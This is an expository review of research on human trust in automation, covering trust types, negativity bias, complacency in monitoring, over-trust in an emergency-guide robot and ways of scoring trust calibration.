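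"Starting belief" also needs careful interpretation because it is estimated by fitting the model to ratings people gave during the task. Before the task, participants practised on eight trials in which the detector was right exactly half the time. Chung and Yang told them that this detector was only for illustration, but its errors may still have lowered some participants' trust in the real one. If someone's trust collapsed in the first few trials and stayed low, fitting the model could easily produce a low starting belief instead of capturing the drop.

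That last possibility matters for the perfect automation schema. None of the three types Chung and Yang describe starts with high trust that then collapses, but two summary numbers are a crude way to look for that pattern. Someone whose trust collapsed halfway through would fit the model badly and might be classified as an oscillator, while someone whose trust collapsed early might be classified as a disbeliever.

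### High expectations and the other traits

Before the experiment, participants completed questionnaires that measured 28 characteristics, including personality, mood, cultural values and both halves of the schema. Seven of the 28 differed between the types. The oscillators scored highest on extraversion, positive mood, intellect (broad interests and imagination) and "masculinity" (here, a belief in traditional roles for men and women). The disbelievers scored highest on neuroticism and lowest on high expectations and performance expectancy (the belief that an automated system would help them do better work).

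All-or-none thinking did not differ between the types. High expectations did, but scores were low in every group, averaging 2.14 out of 5 for the oscillators, 1.88 for the Bayesian decision makers and 1.55 for the disbelievers. All three are below even the average in Merritt and colleagues' 2019 sample, so the groups differed in how firmly they rejected the idea of near-perfect machines. Yet even the disbelievers averaged 5.24 out of 7 on performance expectancy, which means they thought automation would be useful without expecting it to be nearly perfect.

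The result for high expectations agrees with Lyons and Guznov's, but it provides little evidence about how people react to errors, because the types reflect how high a person's trust was and how erratically it moved, not how far it fell after a failure. A better test would use the weights the model assigns to each person. If the schema is right, people who score high on all-or-none thinking should have a larger *f* relative to *s*.

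Seven differences are clearly more than the one or two expected by chance from 28 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, although they are not independent because some of the characteristics overlap (cheerful people tend to be extraverted). It is harder to tell which of the seven are real, because none passes a simple correction for 28 comparisons. That correction requires a p-value below about 0.002, and the smallest of the seven, for high expectations, was 0.008.

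The groups were also small. Chung and Yang sorted people separately at five levels of reliability, which left an average of about three oscillators per level. The oscillators' average masculinity score was 2.38, with a margin of error of about 0.65, which is larger than the 0.57 difference between them and the Bayesian group.

A replicated result is stronger evidence than any single p-value. Bhat and colleagues measured the schema and the same five personality traits. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) measured personality but not the schema. In that study, 70 students used a driving simulator in which the car sometimes asked them to take over, and they rated their trust every 25 seconds. The researchers grouped them into three profiles, with 31 believers, 23 oscillators and 16 disbelievers.

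| Characteristic | Chung and Yang | Bhat and colleagues | Avetisyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expectations | Differed | Differed | Not measured |
| Extraversion | Differed | Differed | No clear difference |
| Agreeableness | No clear difference | Differed | Reported as differing |
| Neuroticism | Differed | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Intellect or openness | Differed | Borderline | No clear difference |

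The evidence is strongest for high expectations, where the disbelievers scored lower than each of the other types in both studies that measured them. Extraversion has the next strongest evidence, with the disbelievers scoring lower than the oscillators in both of the Michigan drone studies. The evidence for agreeableness is weaker than it appears in the table, because the test statistic that Avetisyan and colleagues report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, not the 0.033 printed beside it.

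### Predicting a person's type from a questionnaire

If traits could predict a person's type, a designer could adapt an aid to its user before the user had seen it work. Chung and Yang tried to predict type with a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions about their scores. The tree used the seven characteristics and was 70% accurate. But 91 of the 130 participants (70%) were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing "Bayesian" for everyone would have been equally accurate.

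Overall accuracy can understate how useful such a tool is. Guessing "Bayesian" every time never identifies a disbeliever, while a tree with the same accuracy might find some but misclassify a few of the others. A designer who mainly wants to prevent disuse might accept those errors. More elaborate methods have not done much better. The same researchers later tested five of them on 26 people set aside for that purpose. The best methods classified 19 correctly, compared with about 18 for guessing "Bayesian" every time.

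Avetisyan and colleagues report a much higher accuracy of 89%, but they predicted the profiles from some of the same measures of personality, emotions and trust that they had used to form them. That makes high accuracy almost guaranteed, so the result does not show that a questionnaire could be used to predict how a new driver's trust will change.

Asking people about their trust a few times seems more promising. When Guo and Yang gave their model only the first five ratings and one more every ten trials, its typical error was 0.076. Starting with 40 ratings instead of five reduced the error only to 0.068.

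### What moves trust from one trial to the next

Researchers use the term negativity bias to mean that a failure changes trust more than a success does. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured this bias with a memory task. Participants looked at 150 pictures and later saw 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen before. For each pair, they chose the picture they remembered, saw an aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

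| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Person's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own choices were the same, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success. This difference need not be an overreaction, because failures are more informative to someone who expects success. In the Beta model, an unbiased person with α = 8 and β = 2, who gives successes and failures an equal weight of 1, has a trust of 0.80. A success raises it by 0.018, and a failure lowers it by 0.073, four times as much.

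A well-calibrated person has to react more strongly to failures than to successes. An aid that is 80% reliable succeeds four times for every failure, so trust in it stays level only if each failure lowers trust by as much as four successes raise it. The required ratio is about 2.3 for a 70% reliable aid and 9 for a 90% reliable one. By this standard, the participants' ratio of about three was not excessive. Their final trust in the three aids averaged 57, 74 and 82, which followed the order of the aids' actual reliability and was not far from it.

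The size of a single adjustment did not depend on the aid's reliability, so people apparently ended up trusting the less reliable aids less because those aids failed more often. The size also did not depend on a person's propensity to trust, even though propensity predicted trust at the end. The second finding fits the drone data, in which most of the gap between the types existed from the start, but it fits less well with the baggage-screening study by Pop and colleagues, in which people with high expectancy responded more strongly to changes in reliability.

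Two other things did affect the adjustments. One was the outcome. Among people whose first choice had been right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer, compared with 3.7 if they ended up with the right one. The researchers call this outcome bias, because the aid's advice was equally bad in both cases. However, people were not assigned to these outcomes. Those who dropped a right answer for the aid's wrong one probably trusted the aid more at that moment, or were less sure of their memory, than those who kept their choice. People who trust an aid more can lose more trust when it fails, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the outcome.

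The person's own ability also influenced trust. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). A wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust more when the first choice had been right, though this difference could be due to chance. Both patterns may be rational, although the researchers treat them as departures from rationality. An aid that is right only when its user is right adds nothing, so people deciding whether an aid is worth consulting should give it more credit for answers they could not have found alone. An aid that errs on a picture the person remembered has failed on what looked like an easy case, which can be a sign of a poor aid, as in the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues.

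Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), a research group in Melbourne, questioned whether everyone loses trust faster than they gain it. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, they had 51 people supervise a group of simulated robots searching for survivors and report each rise or fall in their trust. They classed 59% as gaining and losing trust at about the same rate, 33% as quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% as the reverse.

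Williams and colleagues sorted people by how strongly their trust carried over from one moment to the next during good and bad spells, so their groups are not the same as the Michigan types. They did not sort people by how strongly trust responded to the robots' performance, and the two measures do not always agree. In the "symmetric" majority, poor performance had nearly three times as much effect on trust as good performance. In the group that was supposedly quick to lose trust, the fitted effect of performance had the wrong sign, with better performance slightly lowering trust. The study gives good reason not to assume that one curve fits everybody, but its percentages are weak evidence about how many people are free of negativity bias.

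## Operators who stopped checking: complacency and the evacuation robot

An error can lower trust only if someone notices it. In most experiments on the loss of trust, the researchers either told participants whether the aid had been right or made its error obvious. Operators at work often have to discover errors for themselves, and those who have stopped checking may go on trusting an aid that is failing. Researchers call it complacency when people check an aid less than they should because they assume it is working. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System classifies some aircraft incidents under complacency, which its coding manual attributes to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

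### One automated task among three

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail what seems to be one of these experiments, with 24 participants.

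Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while an automated system monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from its normal position. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that, the fault corrected itself.

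For half of the participants, the automation's reliability never changed. For six of them, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and for the other six it caught 9. For the remaining 12 participants, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Reliability averaged 72% in both halves of the sample, so they differed only in whether it varied.

The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But they also said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

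In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's failures they caught. In every later block, the group with variable reliability caught significantly more. After 40 minutes its detection rate was above 80%, while the rate in the group with constant reliability stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

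Missed failures may do little harm while the automation is working. Suppose it catches 14 of 16 malfunctions, and one operator notices 80% of the rest while another notices 40%. Together with the automation, the first operator catches 97.5% of all malfunctions and the second catches 92.5%. If the automation then stops working and both operators keep noticing malfunctions at the same rates, the figures fall to 80% and 40%. Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the malfunctions caught by either the person or the computer. The variable group did better throughout, especially after the automation had failed completely.

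### Why people stop looking

Checking the gauges takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel. When operators check and find nothing wrong, they have some reason to think the check was unnecessary, and after many such checks the gauges no longer seem to need attention. Operators who stop checking then miss the failures that would have given them a reason to start again. In this simulation, an unnoticed malfunction went away after ten seconds, so participants could easily have believed that the automation was better than it was.

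The second experiment in the 1993 paper supports the idea that attention is the cause. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So people can monitor a machine well for a while if they have nothing else to do, and poor checking may reflect a heavy workload rather than over-trust.

Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking research that supports this, in which operators who missed an automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed them. But they also cite two failed attempts to cure complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen. Apparently, operators can miss errors on gauges in plain view if they are thinking about the fuel task.

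A long run of successes can't be the whole explanation, though. The least reliable automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, yet its users did not catch a significantly larger share of the misses than people whose automation missed only two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this surprising. Their explanation had been about consistency rather than success. They borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a premature cognitive commitment, a mindset that a person forms on first meeting a device and that strengthens each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, an operator can settle into a routine with a mediocre machine as easily as with a good one, and a change in reliability breaks the routine.

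The experiment had six people at each level of constant reliability, so it could have missed a real difference between the levels. Merritt and colleagues describe another study in which people caught more failures when reliability was lower, although they still caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. The evidence that varying the reliability has an effect is stronger than the evidence that its level has none.

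According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have shown that handing the task back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. The paper presents a model intended to explain this finding in psychological terms.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the shortcut that Dzindolet's team blamed for misuse in the soldier experiments. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. A student who accepts the contrast detector's output without studying the slide skips a check, much as an operator does by ignoring the gauges.

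The review also found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. These findings make it harder to blame the 1993 results on inexperienced participants.

### How much checking is enough?

Calling an operator complacent implies that they should have checked more. But attention is limited, so ignoring a machine that hardly ever fails may be sensible. Some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed a failure. Merritt and colleagues point out that this is rather circular, because it defines the behaviour by the result it is supposed to explain. It also confuses carelessness with bad luck, because an operator who checks as often as anyone reasonably could will still occasionally miss a failure, while one who never checks may work for years before a failure occurs.

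The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they ought to. A simple model of the gauge task shows what that requires. Suppose that each look at the gauges costs the operator an amount *c* in worse performance on the other tasks, that catching a malfunction is worth *v*, and that the automation misses *n* malfunctions in ten minutes. Each of these lasts ten seconds. An operator who looks every ten seconds catches them all, so there is no point in looking more often. An operator who looks every *T* seconds, where *T* is more than ten, catches a share 10/*T* of them and makes 600/*T* looks. The net benefit is:

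benefit = (10 / *T*) × (*n* × *v* − 60 × *c*)

The second bracket does not contain *T*. If it is positive, the operator should make *T* as small as is useful and look every ten seconds, and if it is negative, the operator should never look. Looking occasionally is never the best policy. The same was true earlier of following an aid in a random 85% of cases.

With the better automation (*n* = 2), looking is worthwhile if catching a malfunction is worth more than 30 looks. With the worse automation (*n* = 7), the threshold is about nine looks. The operator should therefore check the gauges every ten seconds with either machine if catching a malfunction is worth 100 looks, and ignore them with either if it is worth five. Reliability changes the answer only when the value is between about nine and 30 looks.

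*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also finds that the best checking strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. The model assigns a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a strategy with a higher penalty than others did. But their strategy improved over time, which, according to the paper, is inconsistent with complacency.

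That is good evidence that people don't grow steadily more careless, but weaker evidence against complacency in the sense of checking too little, because a strategy can improve for two hours and still be poor at the end.

The 1992 results give a better reason to call reduced checking a failing. If the constant group had neglected the gauges in order to do the other tasks well, it should have done better at those tasks, but the two groups performed about equally with the joystick and the fuel. The difference in how many malfunctions they caught is also hard to explain as a sensible division of attention. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block had more to gain from checking than people whose automation missed seven in one block and two in the next, but they caught a smaller share.

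One could defend the constant group's behavior, since monitoring takes effort and these participants may have been content with the result of working less hard. With only 12 people in each group, a modest gain on the manual tasks could also have gone undetected. The instructions that Parasuraman and colleagues describe don't specify how much a missed malfunction mattered, so nobody can say how often participants should have checked the gauges. Participants were told to concentrate on the other two tasks, and some may have reasonably concluded that the gauges mattered less.

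To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to tell participants the penalty for each missed malfunction and each lapse on the other tasks, then record how often they check the automation. Participants who check less often than those penalties justify are complacent, even if they miss nothing. The experimenter could also raise the penalty for a missed malfunction halfway through. Participants who are managing their attention sensibly should then check more often, while those in a fixed routine would check as often as before.

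Operators of real systems must check many more times to catch each failure, because these systems fail far less often than the ones in these experiments. An operator who has ten seconds to catch a failure that happens once in 1,000 hours must look 360,000 times to be sure of catching it. In an aircraft full of passengers, catching the failure may well justify that many looks, but hardly anyone could keep it up. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes this as the usual position of people who supervise modern automation, who must intervene very rarely but at critical moments.

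That paper's title also distinguishes between disengaging from a task and becoming less vigilant while still engaged in it. The two show up differently in a supervisor's eye movements, but a simple count of looks would miss the difference. An optimal-checking model describes a decision about where to look, so it explains little about someone who is looking at the right gauge but no longer taking it in.

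### A questionnaire for complacency

If some people are more prone to complacency than others, a questionnaire might identify them before they take charge of a machine. For 25 years, most researchers used a scale of 16 statements by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. One statement is that the respondent feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Someone who agrees has a good opinion of cash machines, but may or may not check the receipt.

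Merritt and colleagues' 2019 paper was mainly an attempt to replace that scale. They wrote ten statements about using and monitoring automation, many of which ask people to imagine being busy, and gave them to the same 475 online respondents who supplied the perfect automation schema data described earlier. Based on the answers, the statements fell into two groups of five. The alleviating workload group is about handing tasks over to automation ("Automation should be used to ease people's workload"). The monitoring group is about whether automation needs watching once it has taken over ("It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running"). A high monitoring score means that the person sees less need to check.

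The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14. Respondents mostly agreed that it makes sense to delegate to machines, averaging 4.03 out of 5, but their average on monitoring was exactly 3, the midpoint. Many people evidently like to use automation and still think they should monitor it.

The researchers tested whether the scales predicted complacency by asking people how often they would monitor a machine in five imaginary situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a full passenger jet on autopilot. The answers ranged from "never" to "constantly".

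| Correlation with | Alleviating workload | Monitoring (high = less need to check) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the person would check | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| High expectations | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| All-or-none thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Older complacency scale | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Only the monitoring statements clearly predicted how often people said they would check. The older scale had a correlation of −0.08 with those answers. Like the alleviating-workload statements, it seems to measure a general liking for automation. This is a problem for earlier studies that used it to measure a tendency not to check.

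The monitoring scale also improved the prediction of stated checking when the analysis already included propensity to trust, both halves of the schema, the older scale and a liking for multitasking. Those five measures explained 6% of the variation, and adding the new scales raised this to 16%.

The success is less impressive than it looks, because people who call constant monitoring a waste of time are bound to say they would monitor less, and nobody in the study had to monitor anything. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the scale with eye tracking. They also note that their respondents mostly knew low-stakes automation, such as satellite navigation, and that airline pilots might answer differently.

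After correcting for random error in the answers, monitoring shares about 4% of its variation with propensity to trust, compared with about 42% for alleviating workload. A person's readiness to trust machines is thus much more closely related to whether they would hand over a task than to whether they would then watch it. That fits the 1993 result, in which what else people had to do while watching the gauges made such a difference.

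Monitoring is more closely related to the perfect automation schema, but only to one half of it. People with high expectations saw less need to check and said they would check less often (a correlation of −0.25). All-or-none thinking had no clear relation to either. High expectations may therefore reduce checking while a machine appears to work, and all-or-none thinking may make people react badly once they discover that it has failed. If so, someone who holds both beliefs would notice fewer errors than other people but lose more trust over each one. Researchers have not tested this sequence, and such a small correlation between two questionnaires is weak evidence for its first step.

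### The robot in the smoke

Complacency explains why people might keep trusting a machine whose errors they haven't seen, but not why people in a Georgia Tech experiment, after seeing a robot make mistakes, still followed it during what appeared to be a fire.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and their colleagues staged the emergency. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the study was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In the conference room, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

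While the volunteer was reading, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in exploratory tests of more serious failures. In some, the robot had stopped moving and an experimenter had said it was broken. In others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told Research & Development World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. So even in the exploratory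 tests, 11 of the 16 followed it.

Wagner's explanation was that people seem to believe that robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault". This belief is close to the perfect automation schema, but the schema explains only part of the result. It also predicts that trust will fall sharply after an error, yet half of the volunteers in the main experiment had just watched the robot make an error and followed it anyway.

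However, the experiment does not show that the volunteers still trusted the robot after its error, because it recorded only whether they followed it. They may have seen no better option, since leaving the way they had come in meant walking into smoke. Following even a dubious robot in another direction was not obviously foolish. The 11 people in the exploratory tests are better evidence of over-trust, at least those who headed for a dark room with furniture in the way.

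The same researchers had found a very different result in two online experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), 235 people had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice, and chose before each round whether to use a robot guide. The robot either found the exit within 30 seconds or performed badly, taking 90 seconds or leading them to a corner with no exit and stopping there. The share of people who reported trusting the robot fell by 53% when it performed badly, and people who did not trust it tended not to use it in the second round.

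The maze experiment makes time pressure a less convincing explanation for why people followed the robot in the smoke. Maze participants were also in a hurry, either to earn a bonus for a quick exit or to "survive" by getting out before a deadline, yet they abandoned bad robots. But the maze was a browser game, so they had no reason to fear for their lives. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the stress of the emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that danger encourages over-trust, and that people may be glad to hand responsibility for a frightening decision to someone or something else.

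A less dramatic difference is that the maze robot failed at the same job it was about to do again, whereas the robot in the building failed to find a conference room and then had to point to an emergency exit. A volunteer could reasonably suppose that a machine labelled as an emergency guide would direct people to the exits correctly even if it couldn't find a meeting room. In Lee and See's terms, this would be functional specificity rather than a failure to learn from the error. It would also explain why volunteers questioned the robot's directions when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency.

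Whether people follow a robot also seems to depend on the alternatives. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants in a simulated emergency could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the people. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a virtual experiment with a similar choice, in which more people followed a robot that led them all the way than a series of stationary robots that each pointed to the next. The volunteers at Georgia Tech had no crowd to follow, and only the robot was giving directions in the hallway, which may partly explain why they followed it.

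They also knew they were in a university study. The researchers had begun by asking them to follow the robot, so continuing to follow it may have seemed like part of the task. Few people would also expect a university study to expose them to a real fire. Wagner himself warns that laboratory results may not show how people would behave in a real emergency. He argues for more realistic experiments, although these are hard to run without frightening people or putting them at risk.

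The sample was also small. All thirteen people in the main experiment who had seen the robot fail still followed it, but the true share who would refuse could be as high as about 20%. The result does rule out that nearly everyone abandons a machine after a single visible mistake.

The evacuation experiment can't show who is most likely to over-trust a robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the influence of existing attitudes to automation on people's decisions as still speculative. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so a questionnaire on the perfect automation schema could not have predicted who would. It might have predicted who followed reluctantly, but to test that, the researchers would have needed to measure trust as well as record which way people walked.

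## Does better-calibrated trust improve performance?

Researchers have found only a weak relationship between how well people's trust matches what a machine can do and how well they perform with it. Research on over-trust and under-trust usually assumes that better-calibrated trust improves performance, because a person who knows how good an aid is should use it better than a person who doesn't. According to *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (2021), the literature seems to have reached a consensus that calibrated trust is highly desirable. Part of the difficulty in testing the assumption is deciding how to score calibration.

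### Three ways to score calibration

Suppose an aid's reliability rises from 80% to 95% over four blocks of trials, and three people rate their trust in it from 0 to 100 after each block.

| | Aid 80% reliable | 85% | 90% | 95% | Average gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 1 |
| User B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 5 | 0 |
| User C | 50 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 15 | 3 |

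The average gap is how far a person's ratings are, on average, from the aid's reliability. User B is the best calibrated by this measure, with a gap of 5 points compared with A's 20. But B's ratings have no resolution, so of the two, only A's ratings track the change in reliability.

The slope is how many points a rating moves when reliability moves by one point:

slope = sum of (reliability − average reliability) × (trust − average trust) / sum of (reliability − average reliability)²

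User A's ratings move exactly in step with the aid, while C's move three times too far. Some researchers use a correlation instead, but it equals 1 for both users and so hides this difference. B's ratings never vary, so B's correlation is undefined, and the researcher has to drop B or enter a zero.

A researcher can also ask people at the end whether the aid got better, got worse or stayed the same. This measures whether they noticed the trend, without needing a trust rating. User B may have noticed the improvement and seen no reason to move the slider. The question doesn't measure how much people trust the aid, though, so A and C could both answer correctly.

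The average gap between trust and reliability comes closest to the definition of calibration, but it is the hardest measure to defend because it subtracts a percentage from a trust rating. A person who moves a slider to 80 may only mean that they trust the aid a good deal, not that they think it is right in 80 cases out of 100.

Even a careful user could reasonably use a different scale. On a yes-or-no task, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. The user could sensibly rate that aid 0 and a perfect aid 100, which puts an 80% reliable aid at 60. The right ratings for the four blocks would then be 60, 70, 80 and 90. On this scale, user C has the smallest average gap (5 points), followed by A (7.5), and B drops from best to worst (13.75). The right slope is now 2, so user A underreacts to changes in reliability.

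Percentage estimates of the aid's reliability avoid this problem, but they measure a belief about the aid, which is only one part of trust. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose putting trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. In their planned experiment, people sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot that sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. The share they hand over measures reliance directly, but the trust scale still depends on what people mean by their answers.

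### How researchers have scored it

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. Most often, researchers compared average trust in a more reliable aid with average trust in a less reliable one, and counted a higher rating for the better aid as calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this measure is only relative, so people may rate the better aid higher and still trust both far too much.

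Eighteen of the papers compared what people did with the ideal behaviour. In one, by Jensen and others, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an aid. The researchers worked out how many images a participant should delegate, so delegating 18, for example, might count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. This method doesn't need questionnaires, but someone who delegates 18 images may want less work rather than trust the aid too much.

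The survey included only papers that compared trust with the system's actual ability. This excluded many healthcare papers, which aimed to raise trust whether or not it was warranted, and left only two medical papers. None of the 96 papers reported a field study.

The problems have continued since the survey. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust with a single overall rating, although calibration relates trust to something else. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) had no data on how well its system performed, so it measured whether users thought their own trust was appropriate. This measure is poor at detecting over-trust, because people who trust a system too much usually think they trust it the right amount.

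Automatic scoring also has problems. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that classifies a user's trust at each step of a session with an AI system, recorded under-trust on 48 of 144 steps. But its rules classify every user as under-trusting at the start of a session, so some of those 48 steps reflect the rules rather than the user's trust.

### A direct test

In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) asked whether people with better-calibrated trust perform better. Participants screened bags for dangerous objects with the help of an automated aid. Its reliability varied between 80% and 95%, rising from block to block for some participants and falling for others.

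The researchers scored calibration in three ways: how accurately a person perceived the aid's reliability, how much that perception changed as the aid changed, and how much the person's trust changed. In the example above, the first measure resembles the average gap and the other two the slope. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that someone whose trust changes dramatically, like user C, may be overreacting.

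Participants who were aware of the trend in the aid's reliability were better calibrated. A person who hasn't noticed an improvement has no reason to raise their rating, so this suggests that some people are badly calibrated because they miss the change rather than because they see it and refuse to adjust.

Calibration was only weakly linked to performance. Zhang and colleagues report that people who adjusted their trust and their perception of reliability more as the aid changed were not significantly better at the task or at spotting the aid's mistakes.

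The narrow range of reliability may explain much of this. An aid that is 80% to 95% reliable is always worth following for a person who is right 75% of the time alone and can't tell which cases the aid gets wrong, so that person doesn't need to notice that the aid is improving. If reliability runs from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, the best policy changes from ignoring the aid to following it once reliability passes 75%.

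| What the person does | Average accuracy, aid 80–95% reliable | Average accuracy, aid 50–100% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Always works alone | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the aid | 87.5% | 75% |
| Follows the aid only when it is the better judge | 87.5% | 82.5% |

Tracking the aid's reliability raises the score by 7.5 percentage points in the wide range but does not raise it in the narrow one. Suppose users A, B and C treat their ratings as estimates of reliability and follow the aid whenever the estimate is above 75. User B, whose trust never responds to the aid, always follows it and has the highest score, 87.5%. User C follows it only in the last two blocks and scores 83.75%, and user A never follows it and scores 75%.

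Small steps in reliability are also hard to detect. In a block of 40 bags, a rise from 85% to 90% means four errors instead of six. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability. If hardly anyone can perceive the steps, differences between people in how far their ratings moved will be mostly noise, which cannot predict performance.

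The narrow range can't explain everything, however. User A scores 12.5 points lower than user B because A underestimates the aid, so the level of a person's estimate can matter a great deal even when tracking changes doesn't help.

Imperfect indices may explain more of the weak result. Two people with the same opinion of an aid may set the slider differently, so their calibration scores can differ for reasons unrelated to how they use the aid. The indices also don't match one another closely. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* scored calibration with *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell two kinds of case apart. These scores correlated at 0.36 with a trust questionnaire, so the two measures shared about 13% of their variation. The correlation was 0.57 among participants whose aid communicated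 meaningfully and zero among those whose aid's communication was meaningless.

A low correlation is partly expected here, because the questionnaire measures how much people trust the aid, and a well-calibrated user of a bad aid should trust it very little. But the low correlation also means a study's conclusion about calibration can depend on which score the researchers chose.

Behavioural scores would almost certainly show a stronger link with performance. That link would be uninformative if good calibration means following an aid when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, because well-calibrated people would then perform well by definition. To test whether calibration improves performance, researchers need to measure it separately from the decisions that determine the performance score.

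### An aid that improved while trust in it fell

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Rittenberg and colleagues, 2024) covered a much wider range of reliability. Over 300 trials, 98 participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with help from an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. The colours were split 51 to 49, which made the task very hard. Every ten trials, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

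In the group whose aid got worse, trust was high and then fell after a delay, roughly as expected. But trust also fell steadily in the group whose aid was improving. Part of this fall was justified, since people who start with a fairly good opinion of an aid should lower it when the aid does no better than chance. The decline is harder to justify in the later blocks, when the aid was right 80%, 90% and finally 100% of the time.

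The participants received no feedback, so nobody told them whether they or the aid had been right. They could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them. If a person is right with probability *p*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are unrelated, then:

chance of agreement = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

When an aid's accuracy improves from 50% to 100%, it goes from useless to perfect. But someone who is right 65% of the time will see its agreement with them rise only from 50% to 65% of images. If they trust their own judgment, they will conclude that the perfect aid is wrong 35% of the time. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%, so the improvement is easy to notice.

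This may explain why Rittenberg also found that trust changed more with reliability when people were more confident in their own ability. If confident people were also better at the task, they had better evidence of how reliable the aid was. But the formula is only a rough guide, because the aid's recommendation appeared before the image and could have influenced what people thought they saw.

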